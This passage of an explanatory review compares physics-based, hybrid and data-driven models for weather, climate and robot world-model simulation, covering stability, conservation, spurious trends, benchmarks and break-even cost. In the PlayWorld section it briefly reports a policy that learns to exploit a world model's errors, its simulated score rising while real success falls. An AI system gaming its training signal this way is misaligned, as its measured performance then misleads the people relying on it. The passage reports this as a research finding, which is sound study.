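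The solver's benefit was clearer in the structure of the forecasts. Away from the equator, large-scale winds settle into a near balance between pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation. GraphCast's winds departed further from the correct balance as the forecast went on, while the balance in NeuralGCM's barely changed after the first few days. NeuralGCM's forecasts were never as sharp as ECMWF's, but they did not become blurrier with time as GraphCast's did. When both models had trained on data up to 2017, GraphCast's error rose gradually over the following five years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

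Data-driven forecasters have since removed much of the blur by predicting ensembles. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, and ECMWF has trained a version of its data-driven model, AIFS, to minimize CRPS. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports that GenCast scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at every lead time on the 2020 forecasts. Google's WeatherNext 2 beat its predecessor on 99.9% of the tested variables and lead times, according to Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out WeatherNext 2 With Hourly, Probabilistic Forecasts*. A model can evidently forecast ordinary weather accurately without the fluid equations inside it.

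Beucler and colleagues note that data-driven models can do worse than physics-based ones on weather extremes beyond anything in their training data. NeuralGCM has only been partly tested on such extremes. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), it captured the record Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021 up to six days ahead but missed it at ten days. Its 40-year simulation matched the region's temperatures closely, though its hot extremes were slightly too cool.

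### Forty years, then a thousand

NeuralGCM's long runs were less reliable than its forecasts. At a grid spacing of 1.4 degrees (about 155 km at the equator), 35 of 37 two-year simulations finished without becoming unstable. At 2.8 degrees, only 22 of 37 lasted 40 years. If a run is equally likely to fail in any year, the failure rate is about 1.3% a year, which would be hard to notice in a short test. At that rate, about two runs in a million would last 1,000 years.

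Kochkov and colleagues found that all 22 runs that finished followed the observed global warming and had a smaller temperature bias about 1.5 km above the surface than any of the 22 physics-based climate models used for comparison. The two-year runs also produced 83 tropical cyclones in a year, close to the 86 in ERA5.

Later users added a correction that holds the global average of surface pressure fixed. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above, so this keeps the total amount of atmosphere constant. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, ran 37 simulations from 1980 to 2023 with this fix and report results for all 37. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) used the same fix. So the model's built-in fluid equations were not enough to keep it stable, and this single global adjustment seems to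 account for much of the improvement.

Most data-driven forecasters drift or become unstable within months if they keep running. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, was designed for long runs. It predicts the whole atmosphere six hours ahead with a neural network and contains no fluid equations, yet it has run stably for 1,000 simulated years, or about 1.5 million steps. Its successor, ACE2.5, predicts a day at a time. McGibbon and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting weights. All four versions completed 1,000 years, and the average amount of water in the air drifted by less than 0.2% in each run.

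Those runs repeated the same yearly cycle of ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide (CO₂), so they show that the model doesn't drift in a steady climate. Under observed conditions from 1940 to 2020, ACE2.5 followed the global average temperature with an error of 0.05 K but underestimated how much that temperature varies from year to year.

### Conservation as a final correction

ACE2 conserves dry air and moisture exactly because a program corrects its output after every step, a form of projection onto conserved quantities. For moisture, the budget is

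$$\frac{\Delta W}{\Delta t} = E - P$$

where $W$ is the total water in the air, $E$ the evaporation and $P$ the precipitation, all averaged over the globe. Suppose the network predicts 3.00 mm of evaporation and 2.90 mm of precipitation in a day, while the predicted humidity implies that the air gained 0.02 mm. The budget then requires 2.98 mm of precipitation, so the program can multiply the precipitation everywhere by 1.028. Alternatively, it can multiply the evaporation by 0.973.

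Both corrections satisfy the law but can have different effects. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) added each one to the original ACE during training and then quadrupled the CO₂. Neither gave the correct changes in precipitation and evaporation, and the version that rescaled evaporation responded in the wrong direction.

The correction to precipitation and evaporation also has limited influence on a long run, because ACE2.5 only outputs these values and does not feed them into the next step. It makes the rainfall consistent with the humidity that the network has already predicted. The dry-air correction does affect later steps, because it changes the surface pressure, which the model feeds back. It serves much the same purpose as the pressure fix in NeuralGCM.

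ACE2 doesn't conserve energy. *ACE2* (2024), which introduced the model, explains that the energy budget is more complex and that physics-based atmospheric models also have significant errors in it. CliMA is a hybrid climate model that keeps more of the known physics. According to Beucler and colleagues, its solver conserves air, water and energy even with the formulas for small-scale processes switched on.

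### Speed, and choosing which model to keep

NeuralGCM at 1.4 degrees simulates about 190 years in a day on one of Google's AI chips. A physics-based model that resolves large storm clouds simulated 19 days in the same time on 13,824 processor cores, though with a much finer grid. ACE2.5 simulates about 4,400 years a day on one GPU, on a grid of 1 degree. Much of its speed advantage over NeuralGCM comes from predicting a whole day at once with only eight layers of air. NeuralGCM has 32 layers, and its solver has to take short steps to remain numerically stable.

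ACE2.5 loses some forecast accuracy in return. The version with six-hour steps has a CRPS 4–27% worse than ECMWF's ensemble at day 5, but only 1–3% worse at day 15. Longer training would improve the forecasts, but McGibbon and colleagues stopped because it made the multi-decade climate worse for some random starting weights. The version with the lowest short-term error isn't necessarily the best for long runs, as Jendersie and colleagues also found for fluid flow around an obstacle.

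Training can also make the rainfall too smooth. ACE2, which was trained on squared error, has 36% of the fine-scale variation in precipitation that ERA5 has. ACE2.5, which was trained on CRPS plus a similar score for spatial detail, has 86% of it.

The differentiable solver gives NeuralGCM other uses. *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation* (Yuval, 2026) describes training the network directly on NASA's satellite measurements of rain, which helped it simulate extreme rainfall and the timing of rain over the day more accurately. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses the model for seasonal forecasts of tropical cyclones. Google has released the code and the trained models.

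### Right trends for the wrong reasons

Reproducing past warming is weak evidence that a model has learned its causes, because the ERA5 training data already contain the warming. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) required its eight models to train on ERA5 for 1979–2014 and then run through 2024 with only ocean temperatures, sea ice and sunlight as changing inputs. The organisers excluded CO₂ because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and learn when particular events happened.

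Baxter and colleagues compared simulated warming over land from 1981 to 2014 with the 0.96 K in ERA5. The physics-based models ranged from 0.63 to 1.06 K, and the AIMIP models from −0.28 to 1.18 K. Both NeuralGCM versions stayed close to ERA5 in every run. They suggest that this is because NeuralGCM's solver carries the warmth of the ocean air over the land, as the real atmosphere does. ACE2.1, the version of ACE2 that met the AIMIP rules, warmed very little.

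The original ACE2 takes CO₂ as an input and reproduces the warming. But when Baxter and colleagues held its CO₂ constant and let the ocean warm as observed, the land stopped warming. Physics-based models with CO₂ and other such influences fixed still produce about two thirds of the land warming, because the warmer ocean heats the land. ACE2 had learned to predict the warming from the CO₂ level. ACE2.5 has the same fault, and its global warming trend falls to about half when CO₂ is fixed.

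The network in a hybrid model can learn a coincidence in its training data as if it were a physical relationship. NeuralGCM has no CO₂ input, but its stratosphere, the layer above the one where most weather occurs, cools when the ocean warms. In the historical record, rising CO₂ and ozone loss cooled the stratosphere while the ocean was warming. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* that the network probably learned this coincidence. The solver can't prevent this because the network supplies all the heating and cooling by radiation.

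The clearest case of memorising involves the winds high above the equator, which reverse direction roughly every 14 months. A data-driven model called cBottle matched these reversals with a correlation of 0.98 during the training years, but the correlation was −0.1 from 2015 on. cBottle generates each snapshot of the weather separately from the date and the ocean temperatures, so it can't carry an oscillation forward from one snapshot to the next. It must have been reproducing the winds that went with each pattern of ocean temperatures in its training data. NeuralGCM's winds varied a lot but without a regular period, so its solver didn't produce the oscillation either. Baxter and colleagues think too few layers in the stratosphere may be part of the reason.

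The solver gave no clear advantage for regional wind patterns. All the AI and physics-based models underestimated how much summer winds over Europe have changed.

### Climates warmer than the record

AIMIP also asked teams to raise the ocean temperature everywhere by 2 K and 4 K. No observations exist for such a world, so Henn and colleagues compared the results with what physics-based models predict, which is that land warms more than the ocean:

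| Model | Type | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the ocean is 2 K or 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | Captured | Warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | Data-driven | Captured | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Data-driven | Captured | Warms, but no more than the ocean |
| ACE2.1 | Data-driven | Too weak | Cools |
| cBottle | Data-driven | Too weak | Cools |
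| MD-1.5 | Data-driven | Too weak | Cools |

DLESyM shows that a data-driven model can get this right, but it was helped by input that already contained the extra warmth over land. The model fills in the missing ocean temperatures over land by interpolating from the coasts, and the experiment raised those filled-in values too.

NeuralGCM's success has limits. Kochkov and colleagues had found that it responded plausibly to oceans 1 or 2 K warmer, but drifted and departed from expectations at 4 K. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with more runs. For each degree of ocean warming, the air near the surface warmed by this much on average:

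| Simulation | Ocean +2 K | Ocean +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, 36 years | – | 1.05 K |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year | 0.94 K | 0.89 K |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | 0.97 K | 0.75 K |

With the ocean 4 K warmer, NeuralGCM's air warms by only 3.0 K over 36 years, compared with 4.2 K in the physics-based models. The shortfall is much smaller after one year, which is consistent with a slow drift, but the two sets of runs also used different ocean temperatures. NeuralGCM's lack of a proper land surface probably causes part of the gap.

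NeuralGCM's rainfall increased by about 4.1% per degree of warming, not far from the 3.4% in the physics-based models. Its winds were less accurate. For each degree of warming, the southern jet stream moved 0.64 degrees of latitude towards the equator in NeuralGCM, but 0.38 degrees towards the pole in the physics-based models. The solver computes the wind from differences in temperature, and the network had put the heating and cooling of the upper air in the wrong places, so the winds were wrong even though the equation was correct.

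### Learning from simulated climates

Data-driven models can simulate warmer climates if their training data include them. Observations don't, so *ACE2-SOM* (2024) was trained on simulations by a physics-based model with present-day, doubled and quadrupled CO₂. It is a version of ACE2 coupled to a slab ocean, a single layer of water that stores heat. In a test with three times the present CO₂, a level absent from its training data, its errors in the average climate were 54–96% smaller than those of the same physics-based model on a coarser grid.

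ACE2-SOM failed when CO₂ quadrupled suddenly. The real ocean takes years to warm, but the network's atmosphere reached its final temperature within about 90 days, far ahead of its own ocean, violating conservation of energy. Every climate in its training data had already settled, so a given CO₂ level always came with the same temperature, and the network had no examples that would let it separate the two.

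*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) added training simulations in which the ocean warmed steadily while CO₂ varied randomly, to help the model separate the two effects. According to Beucler and colleagues, the resulting model did so better than either of the earlier versions, including in a test where CO₂ suddenly quadrupled, and needed about 25% fewer training samples. The learned model can only be as accurate as the physics-based model that generated its data, and physics-based models disagree about how much the planet will warm.

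An interactive ocean makes the test harder because observed ocean temperatures no longer constrain the run. SamudrACE couples ACE2 to a learned ocean and has run for 200 years in a constant climate, with realistic average conditions and swings between El Niño and La Niña. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) coupled ACE2 to a physics-based ocean. To keep the coupled model stable, the team had to block heat flow over ice near coasts. They also had to force the freshwater budget to balance, and they have not yet addressed the heat budget. A physics-based ocean absorbs whatever heat the atmosphere gives it, so an atmosphere that doesn't conserve energy can slowly warm or cool the sea.

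Unlike ACE2 and NeuralGCM, CliMA computes radiation from known physics, so a change in CO₂ affects the simulated atmosphere through radiation regardless of ocean conditions. It uses networks and fitted formulas for processes such as the mixing of air between clouds and their surroundings, where the equations are too detailed to solve and observations are more informative.

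## What physical structure costs and when data alone does better

CliMA can compute radiation from known physics because the equations are accurate. Nobody has equally good equations for a towel that a robot pulls from a laundry basket. Even where good equations exist, a developer has to supply the shapes, positions and parameter values, then wait for the solver. The same effort could go into recording more training data for a plain network, and for some tasks that works better.

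### Equations that leave something out

In Patel and colleagues' tests on a cloth flag, PGND, a data-driven model with no springs, improved on the best spring model by about three quarters as much as their hybrid did.

World Labs, which builds generative 3D models, describes in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) a system for turning real robot tasks into simulations. The company says simple models can't fully capture how cables, packaging and tools deform, so it combines several modelling techniques according to what matters for the task. It also says that building a simulation for each task is costly and hard to scale.

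With liquids, the equations are often adequate but a parameter is unknown. In *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot pours from one glass into another. Water and honey need different pouring times, and the robot can't choose the right one without an estimate of the viscosity. The team simulated candidate viscosities and compared how much liquid reached the second glass, stayed in the first and spilled.

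Wear can make a physical parameter out of date. Suppose repeated slides polish the table until $\mu$ falls from 0.25 to 0.22. A block released at 1 m/s now travels 23.2 cm instead of 20.4 cm, and a physics engine using the old $\mu$ and a network trained on the old table both predict this incorrectly. The engineer can refit $\mu$ from one new slide and correct the engine's predictions at every speed, whereas the network needs new slides across the whole range of speeds. But if the wear leaves a groove down the middle of the table, no single $\mu$ fits, and the network may be easier to update.

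### Getting shapes and positions out of images

A physics engine requires the position and shape of every object. PIN-WM's predictions, for example, became several times worse when the shapes were noisy. Soft objects are harder still, because many models represent them as points that software must track from one image to the next, and the software can lose track of the points when a gripper covers them.

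*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) presents 3D World Simulator, a model with no equations of motion. It divides the workspace into a fixed grid of cells one to two centimetres across. One network predicts the grid's contents from its recent contents and the robot's action, and a second turns the prediction into points, camera images and touch readings. Because the cells stay in place, the model doesn't have to track points from one frame to the next.

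The team compared it with three video models and three models that learn from tracked points, using six tasks such as folding cloth, threading a rope and inserting a marker into a holder. Each model predicted 200 steps from recorded actions. Lower is better in every column, and the image error is LPIPS, which uses a trained network to judge how different two pictures look:

| Model | Type | Image error | Error in object's points | Touch error |
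|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | Video | 0.441 | 16.6 | 0.135 |
| Robot4DGen | Video | 0.340 | 16.0 | 0.128 |
| Interactive World Simulator | Video | 0.562 | 17.7 | 0.207 |
| PGND | Tracked points | – | 25.5 | 0.208 |
| PointWorld | Tracked points | – | 21.7 | 0.148 |
| ParticleFormer | Tracked points | – | 20.2 | 0.151 |
| 3D World Simulator | Fixed grid | 0.240 | 11.5 | 0.081 |

The tracked-point models placed the objects less accurately than the video models did, although they work directly in three dimensions. The paper attributes this mainly to hidden parts of the scene. All seven models are learned, so the comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by tracking an object's state but doesn't test whether mechanical laws help. The team also had to adapt some of the video models to predict depth and several camera views, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

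The fixed grid has its own drawback, because nothing prevents an object from fading out of its cells.

Each task needed about 200 episodes, or two hours, of recordings from five cameras, and around 32 hours of training on one graphics card. PGRD trained on minutes of recordings but needed a spring model fitted to each object. To avoid per-object work, the 3D World Simulator team trained one version on Deform360, which has more than 215 hours of recordings of 198 everyday objects. On objects absent from training, this version's average point error was 12.1 mm, compared with 13.4 mm for the best tracked-point model. Its images were worse, with an LPIPS of 0.43 against 0.31, because it had to generate the object's appearance while the other models moved an existing one. A robot arm that was also absent from training used the model to plan movements of a cloth, a rope, a piece of foam and a toy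 sloth.

### The price of a solver, and of replacing it

Solving equations takes time. SuperMimic's network ran more than ten times as fast as its physics engine, and data-driven climate models are far faster than NeuralGCM. Papers on fluid equations have claimed speedups of a thousand times or more.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 articles reporting that a learned method beat a standard solver on a fluid-related equation, and judged that 60 of them had used a weak baseline. Many compared a low-accuracy network with a very accurate solver, although the solver would also run much faster on a coarser grid. Others used an inefficient algorithm as the baseline.

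McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with better solvers. In nine, the better solver was at least a hundred times faster than the original baseline, and in seven it beat the learned method. One of the seven was a 2021 hybrid method by Kochkov and colleagues, who later built NeuralGCM. It puts a network inside a fluid solver and had a reported speedup of 40 to 80 times.

A fair comparison also has to include the cost of making the network. Let $B$ be the total cost of generating the training data and training, $C_s$ the cost of one run of a classical solver that is only as accurate as the network, and $C_n$ the cost of one run of the network. The network pays for itself after

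$$N^* = \frac{B}{C_s - C_n}$$

runs, and never if $C_s$ is smaller than $C_n$. Suppose the solver takes 1 second and the network 0.01 seconds. If the developer generates 1,000 training examples and trains for 30,000 seconds, the network breaks even after about 31,300 runs. Making it ten times faster to run would barely change this figure, because nearly all of the cost comes before the first use.

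McGreivy and Hakim had recommended this measure. By May 2026, according to Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, nobody seemed to have adopted it, and most evaluations still reported only accuracy against a fixed, very precise solver. A review from October, *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), was still calling for stronger baselines. So routine practice has changed little, but several groups have now run careful comparisons:

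- Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, left out the cost of data and training, which favours the networks. On flow through porous rock, two-dimensional turbulence and air flow around cars, networks were much faster at low to moderate accuracy. At high accuracy, the classical solvers won on all three.
- Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, included those costs. For flow through porous rock, a network with an error below 1% needed more than 30,000 runs to break even. They also recalculated a well-known result in which a network was 440 times faster per run. With the up-front costs included, the gain was about 1.5 times.
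- Zhang and colleagues found that networks could need hundreds of thousands of runs to pay off on standard test problems, but fewer as the problems became harder.

The last finding seems to conflict with another result from Huang and colleagues, in which break-even rose from about 30,000 runs to 900,000 when they refined the grid from 64 to 512 points per side. A finer grid does not make the problem harder if the required accuracy stays the same, so the classical solver could stay on its coarse grid while the network needed more computation. Zhang and colleagues made the physics harder, with more turbulent flow, longer rollouts or an extra dimension, so the classical solver had to do more work.

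Break-even is easier to reach in robotics because policy training uses a world model so often. RWM-U makes 409,600 predictions in one round. Speed is therefore a good reason to replace a physics engine with a network when the policy can tolerate moderate errors.

Testing a network on output from the solver that generated its training data can't distinguish a network that learned the physics from one that copied the solver's numerical errors (Patel, 2026, *The Symbol of the Surrogate*). Networks can also sometimes be more accurate than that solver, according to the thesis *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026). Telling these cases apart requires a more accurate reference or a measurement.

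### Letting the robot play

A developer can look for data that contain the missing events instead of adding equations. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PlayWorld* that video models handle contact badly largely because they learn from human demonstrations, which mostly show successful attempts. A model that has rarely seen a gripper miss a carrot tends to show the carrot being picked up even when the gripper would miss.

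Their remedy is to have a robot arm play with objects on a table without supervision. A vision-language model generates tasks from images of the table, such as putting the carrot in the bowl, and an existing general-purpose policy attempts them. The wording of the tasks varies because unfamiliar phrases make the policy behave differently and often fail. When an object drifts towards the edge of the workspace, the next task is to bring it back. The system ran for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight, and collected 30 hours of data with three sets of objects.

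The team trained copies of one video model on different data, then had each predict more than 500 real clips from the robot's recorded actions. The table gives the LPIPS image error:

| Event in the clip | 6 h human demonstrations | 6 h human play | 6 h robot play | 30 h robot play | Robot play, easy clips first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful task | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
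| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

With the same six hours of data, robot play reduced the error on missed grasps, slips and collisions by 13 to 18% but made almost no difference on successful tasks. Five times as much play helped with slips but hardly changed missed grasps, and collisions got slightly worse until the team reordered the training clips. So the kind of data mattered at least as much as the amount. These figures measure how similar the images look, which is only indirect evidence that the motion is right.

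A stronger test is whether the model can predict which policies will work. Yin and colleagues built 18 policies of widely varying quality and ran each 20 times on the robot and 50 times in the model. The correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.88. Even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1, because a policy that succeeds half the time will typically score between about 40% and 60% in 20 real attempts. The model trained on human play did worst. People played in ways that none of the policies did, so their data were varied but covered the wrong situations.

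The team then used reinforcement learning inside the model to improve policies that had learned from ten or fewer demonstrations. The paper reports that real-world success improved by up to 65%, but it gives the baseline as the starting policy in one place and as training in the demonstration-based model in another. It also doesn't specify whether the figure means percentage points. The improved policies also learned to recover from positions they had not practised, for example by scooping up an object.

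Training for longer could make the policies worse. Small errors in the model's depth or contact shift the boundary between success and failure, and a policy that keeps practising in the model learns to exploit those errors. Its score in the model kept rising while its real success rate fell. Yin and colleagues recommend using real trials to decide when to stop training early, or keeping the policy close to its starting point. Thirty hours of varied real data evidently reduce this exploitation but do not eliminate it.

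Real data on this scale are also expensive. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban et al., 2026) points out that each robot recording is specific to one robot body and that failures can damage hardware. DROID, one of the larger collections, contains 350 hours of recordings. Videos of people are plentiful but don't include the motor commands a robot needs. PlayWorld also depends on a policy that is already good enough to play, and its model took two days to train on eight high-end GPUs.

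### Policies trained only on generated data

3D World Simulator directly tests whether a model without equations can replace the robot as a source of demonstrations. For inserting a plug, folding cloth and pushing a T-shaped block, the team collected 100 demonstrations on the real robot and 100 inside the model. They trained four kinds of policy on each set and ran them on the real robot. The paper reports comparable results for the two sets, with slightly lower success for pushing, where the policy saw the scene from a camera position the model had never trained on.

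On the plug task, policies trained on generated images and touch readings did much better than policies trained on real images alone. This shows that the generated touch readings were useful, but not that generated data is better than real data, because the policies trained on real images had no touch readings.

The model needed about 200 real episodes per task, twice the number of demonstrations it replaced, so for one policy and one task, recording the demonstrations directly would take less effort. The model is more useful when a team wants many policies, new camera positions or a way to compare policies without the robot. On the project's web page, Wang, Chou and colleagues warn that the cloth "will look strange" if a user moves the arms to positions the training data doesn't cover.

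### Learning the law or matching the nearest example

In 2024, Kang and colleagues tested whether more data would eventually teach a video model the laws of motion. They trained models on simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple mechanics. The models were nearly perfect within the range of their training data, and more varied training improved them on new combinations of familiar features. Outside the training range they failed, and larger models and more data did not fix this. The models seemed to copy the most similar training clip, and similarity in colour mattered more than similarity in speed.

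Thorpe and colleagues tested newer kinds of model on scenes that look almost the same but have different physics. In one, a ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks that are either wood or steel. In another, a robot arm makes the same push against a wall on floors with different friction. Vision-language models often named the relevant effect but mispredicted outcomes that depend on a threshold, such as whether the tower falls. Video models produced smooth clips that violated the mechanics of contact. The researchers argue for models built around physical quantities, though their tests demonstrate failures and do not rank systems.

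Part of the problem is missing information. A photograph of a block on a table doesn't reveal the friction coefficient, so neither a network of any size nor a physics engine can predict the slide from the photograph alone. The engine's advantage is that its equation includes the coefficient, so we know to measure it. Thorpe and colleagues accept that rich enough interaction data could also reveal such hidden quantities. PlayWorld's robot collects this kind of data, at least for the objects on its table.

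Video models also favour what usually happens. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of real accidents, such as a running child who starts to stumble, and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. Without further guidance, video models tended to continue the clips as routine actions. They came closer to the real outcome when the prompt included a description of the coming accident, which another AI system had inferred from the same earlier frames. The models could therefore generate accidents but tended not to predict them unprompted, much as a model trained on successful grasps predicts that every grasp will succeed.

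In the PhysLoop study, human raters found a similar gap between a video model and simulated motion. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models learn patterns that correlate with physical laws, such as objects falling, but don't enforce those laws.

The good results from PlayWorld and 3D World Simulator are consistent with this. Both papers mostly test their models with the same objects, robot and table used in training, where matching similar examples works well. The same approach is much riskier for a policy that will encounter heavier objects or higher speeds.

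### Which approach suits which conditions

The evidence for built-in structure is strongest when data are scarce. For example, *DGNet* (2026) builds part of a known equation into a network. Trained on limited data, it had a mean squared error 13 times lower than that of the best of three data-driven networks on one problem and 39 times lower on another. This comparison comes from DGNet's developers.

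The conditions in the table can favour different approaches for the same task. For example, a robot that folds many kinds of cloth has only poor equations to work from, which favours data, but it will also handle unfamiliar fabrics, which favours physics. Many entries in the table are based on a single study.

| Condition | Approach favoured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of real data | Fitted physics engine or hybrid | PIN-WM learned from one push. *Contact-UAN* did better with five minutes of data than a data-driven model with about 33 hours |
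| Hours of varied real data for a fixed set of objects | Data-driven | PlayWorld and 3D World Simulator |
| Unlimited data from a simulator | Either | DynaMimic's equations gave only a small gain over SuperMimic |
| Accurate equations with unknown parameters | Physics engine with fitted parameters | PIN-WM recovered friction closely enough for its policy to work on the real robot |
| Roughly correct equations | Hybrid | PGRD on ropes and toys, and the learned drag correction for a quadrotor |
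| Poor equations | Data-driven | Predicting the whole motor torque beat correcting the textbook rule in Dou and colleagues' test |
| Rigid contact at many points of the body | Hybrid, by a small margin | DynaMimic's gains were largest in intense motions with hands, knees or torso on the ground |
| Soft or hidden contact | Data-driven model in three dimensions | 3D World Simulator on cloth, rope and objects held in the hand |
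| Short rollouts from measured or simulated states | Either | SuperMimic and DynaMimic both restart after 0.64 seconds |
| Very long rollouts | Either, with training on rollouts and exact conservation of key totals | ACE2.5 ran for 1,000 years without fluid equations, while NeuralGCM needed a fix to its air pressure |
| New conditions that the known equations cover | Physics engine or hybrid | Kloss and colleagues' hybrid kept working at higher pushing speeds |
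| New conditions that affect the learned part | None without new data | NeuralGCM's jet stream moved the wrong way in a warmer climate |
| Many runs at moderate accuracy | Data-driven | Huang and Stuart's networks were faster on all three problems |
| Few runs, or high accuracy | Classical solver | Break-even after tens of thousands of runs or more, according to Huang and colleagues |
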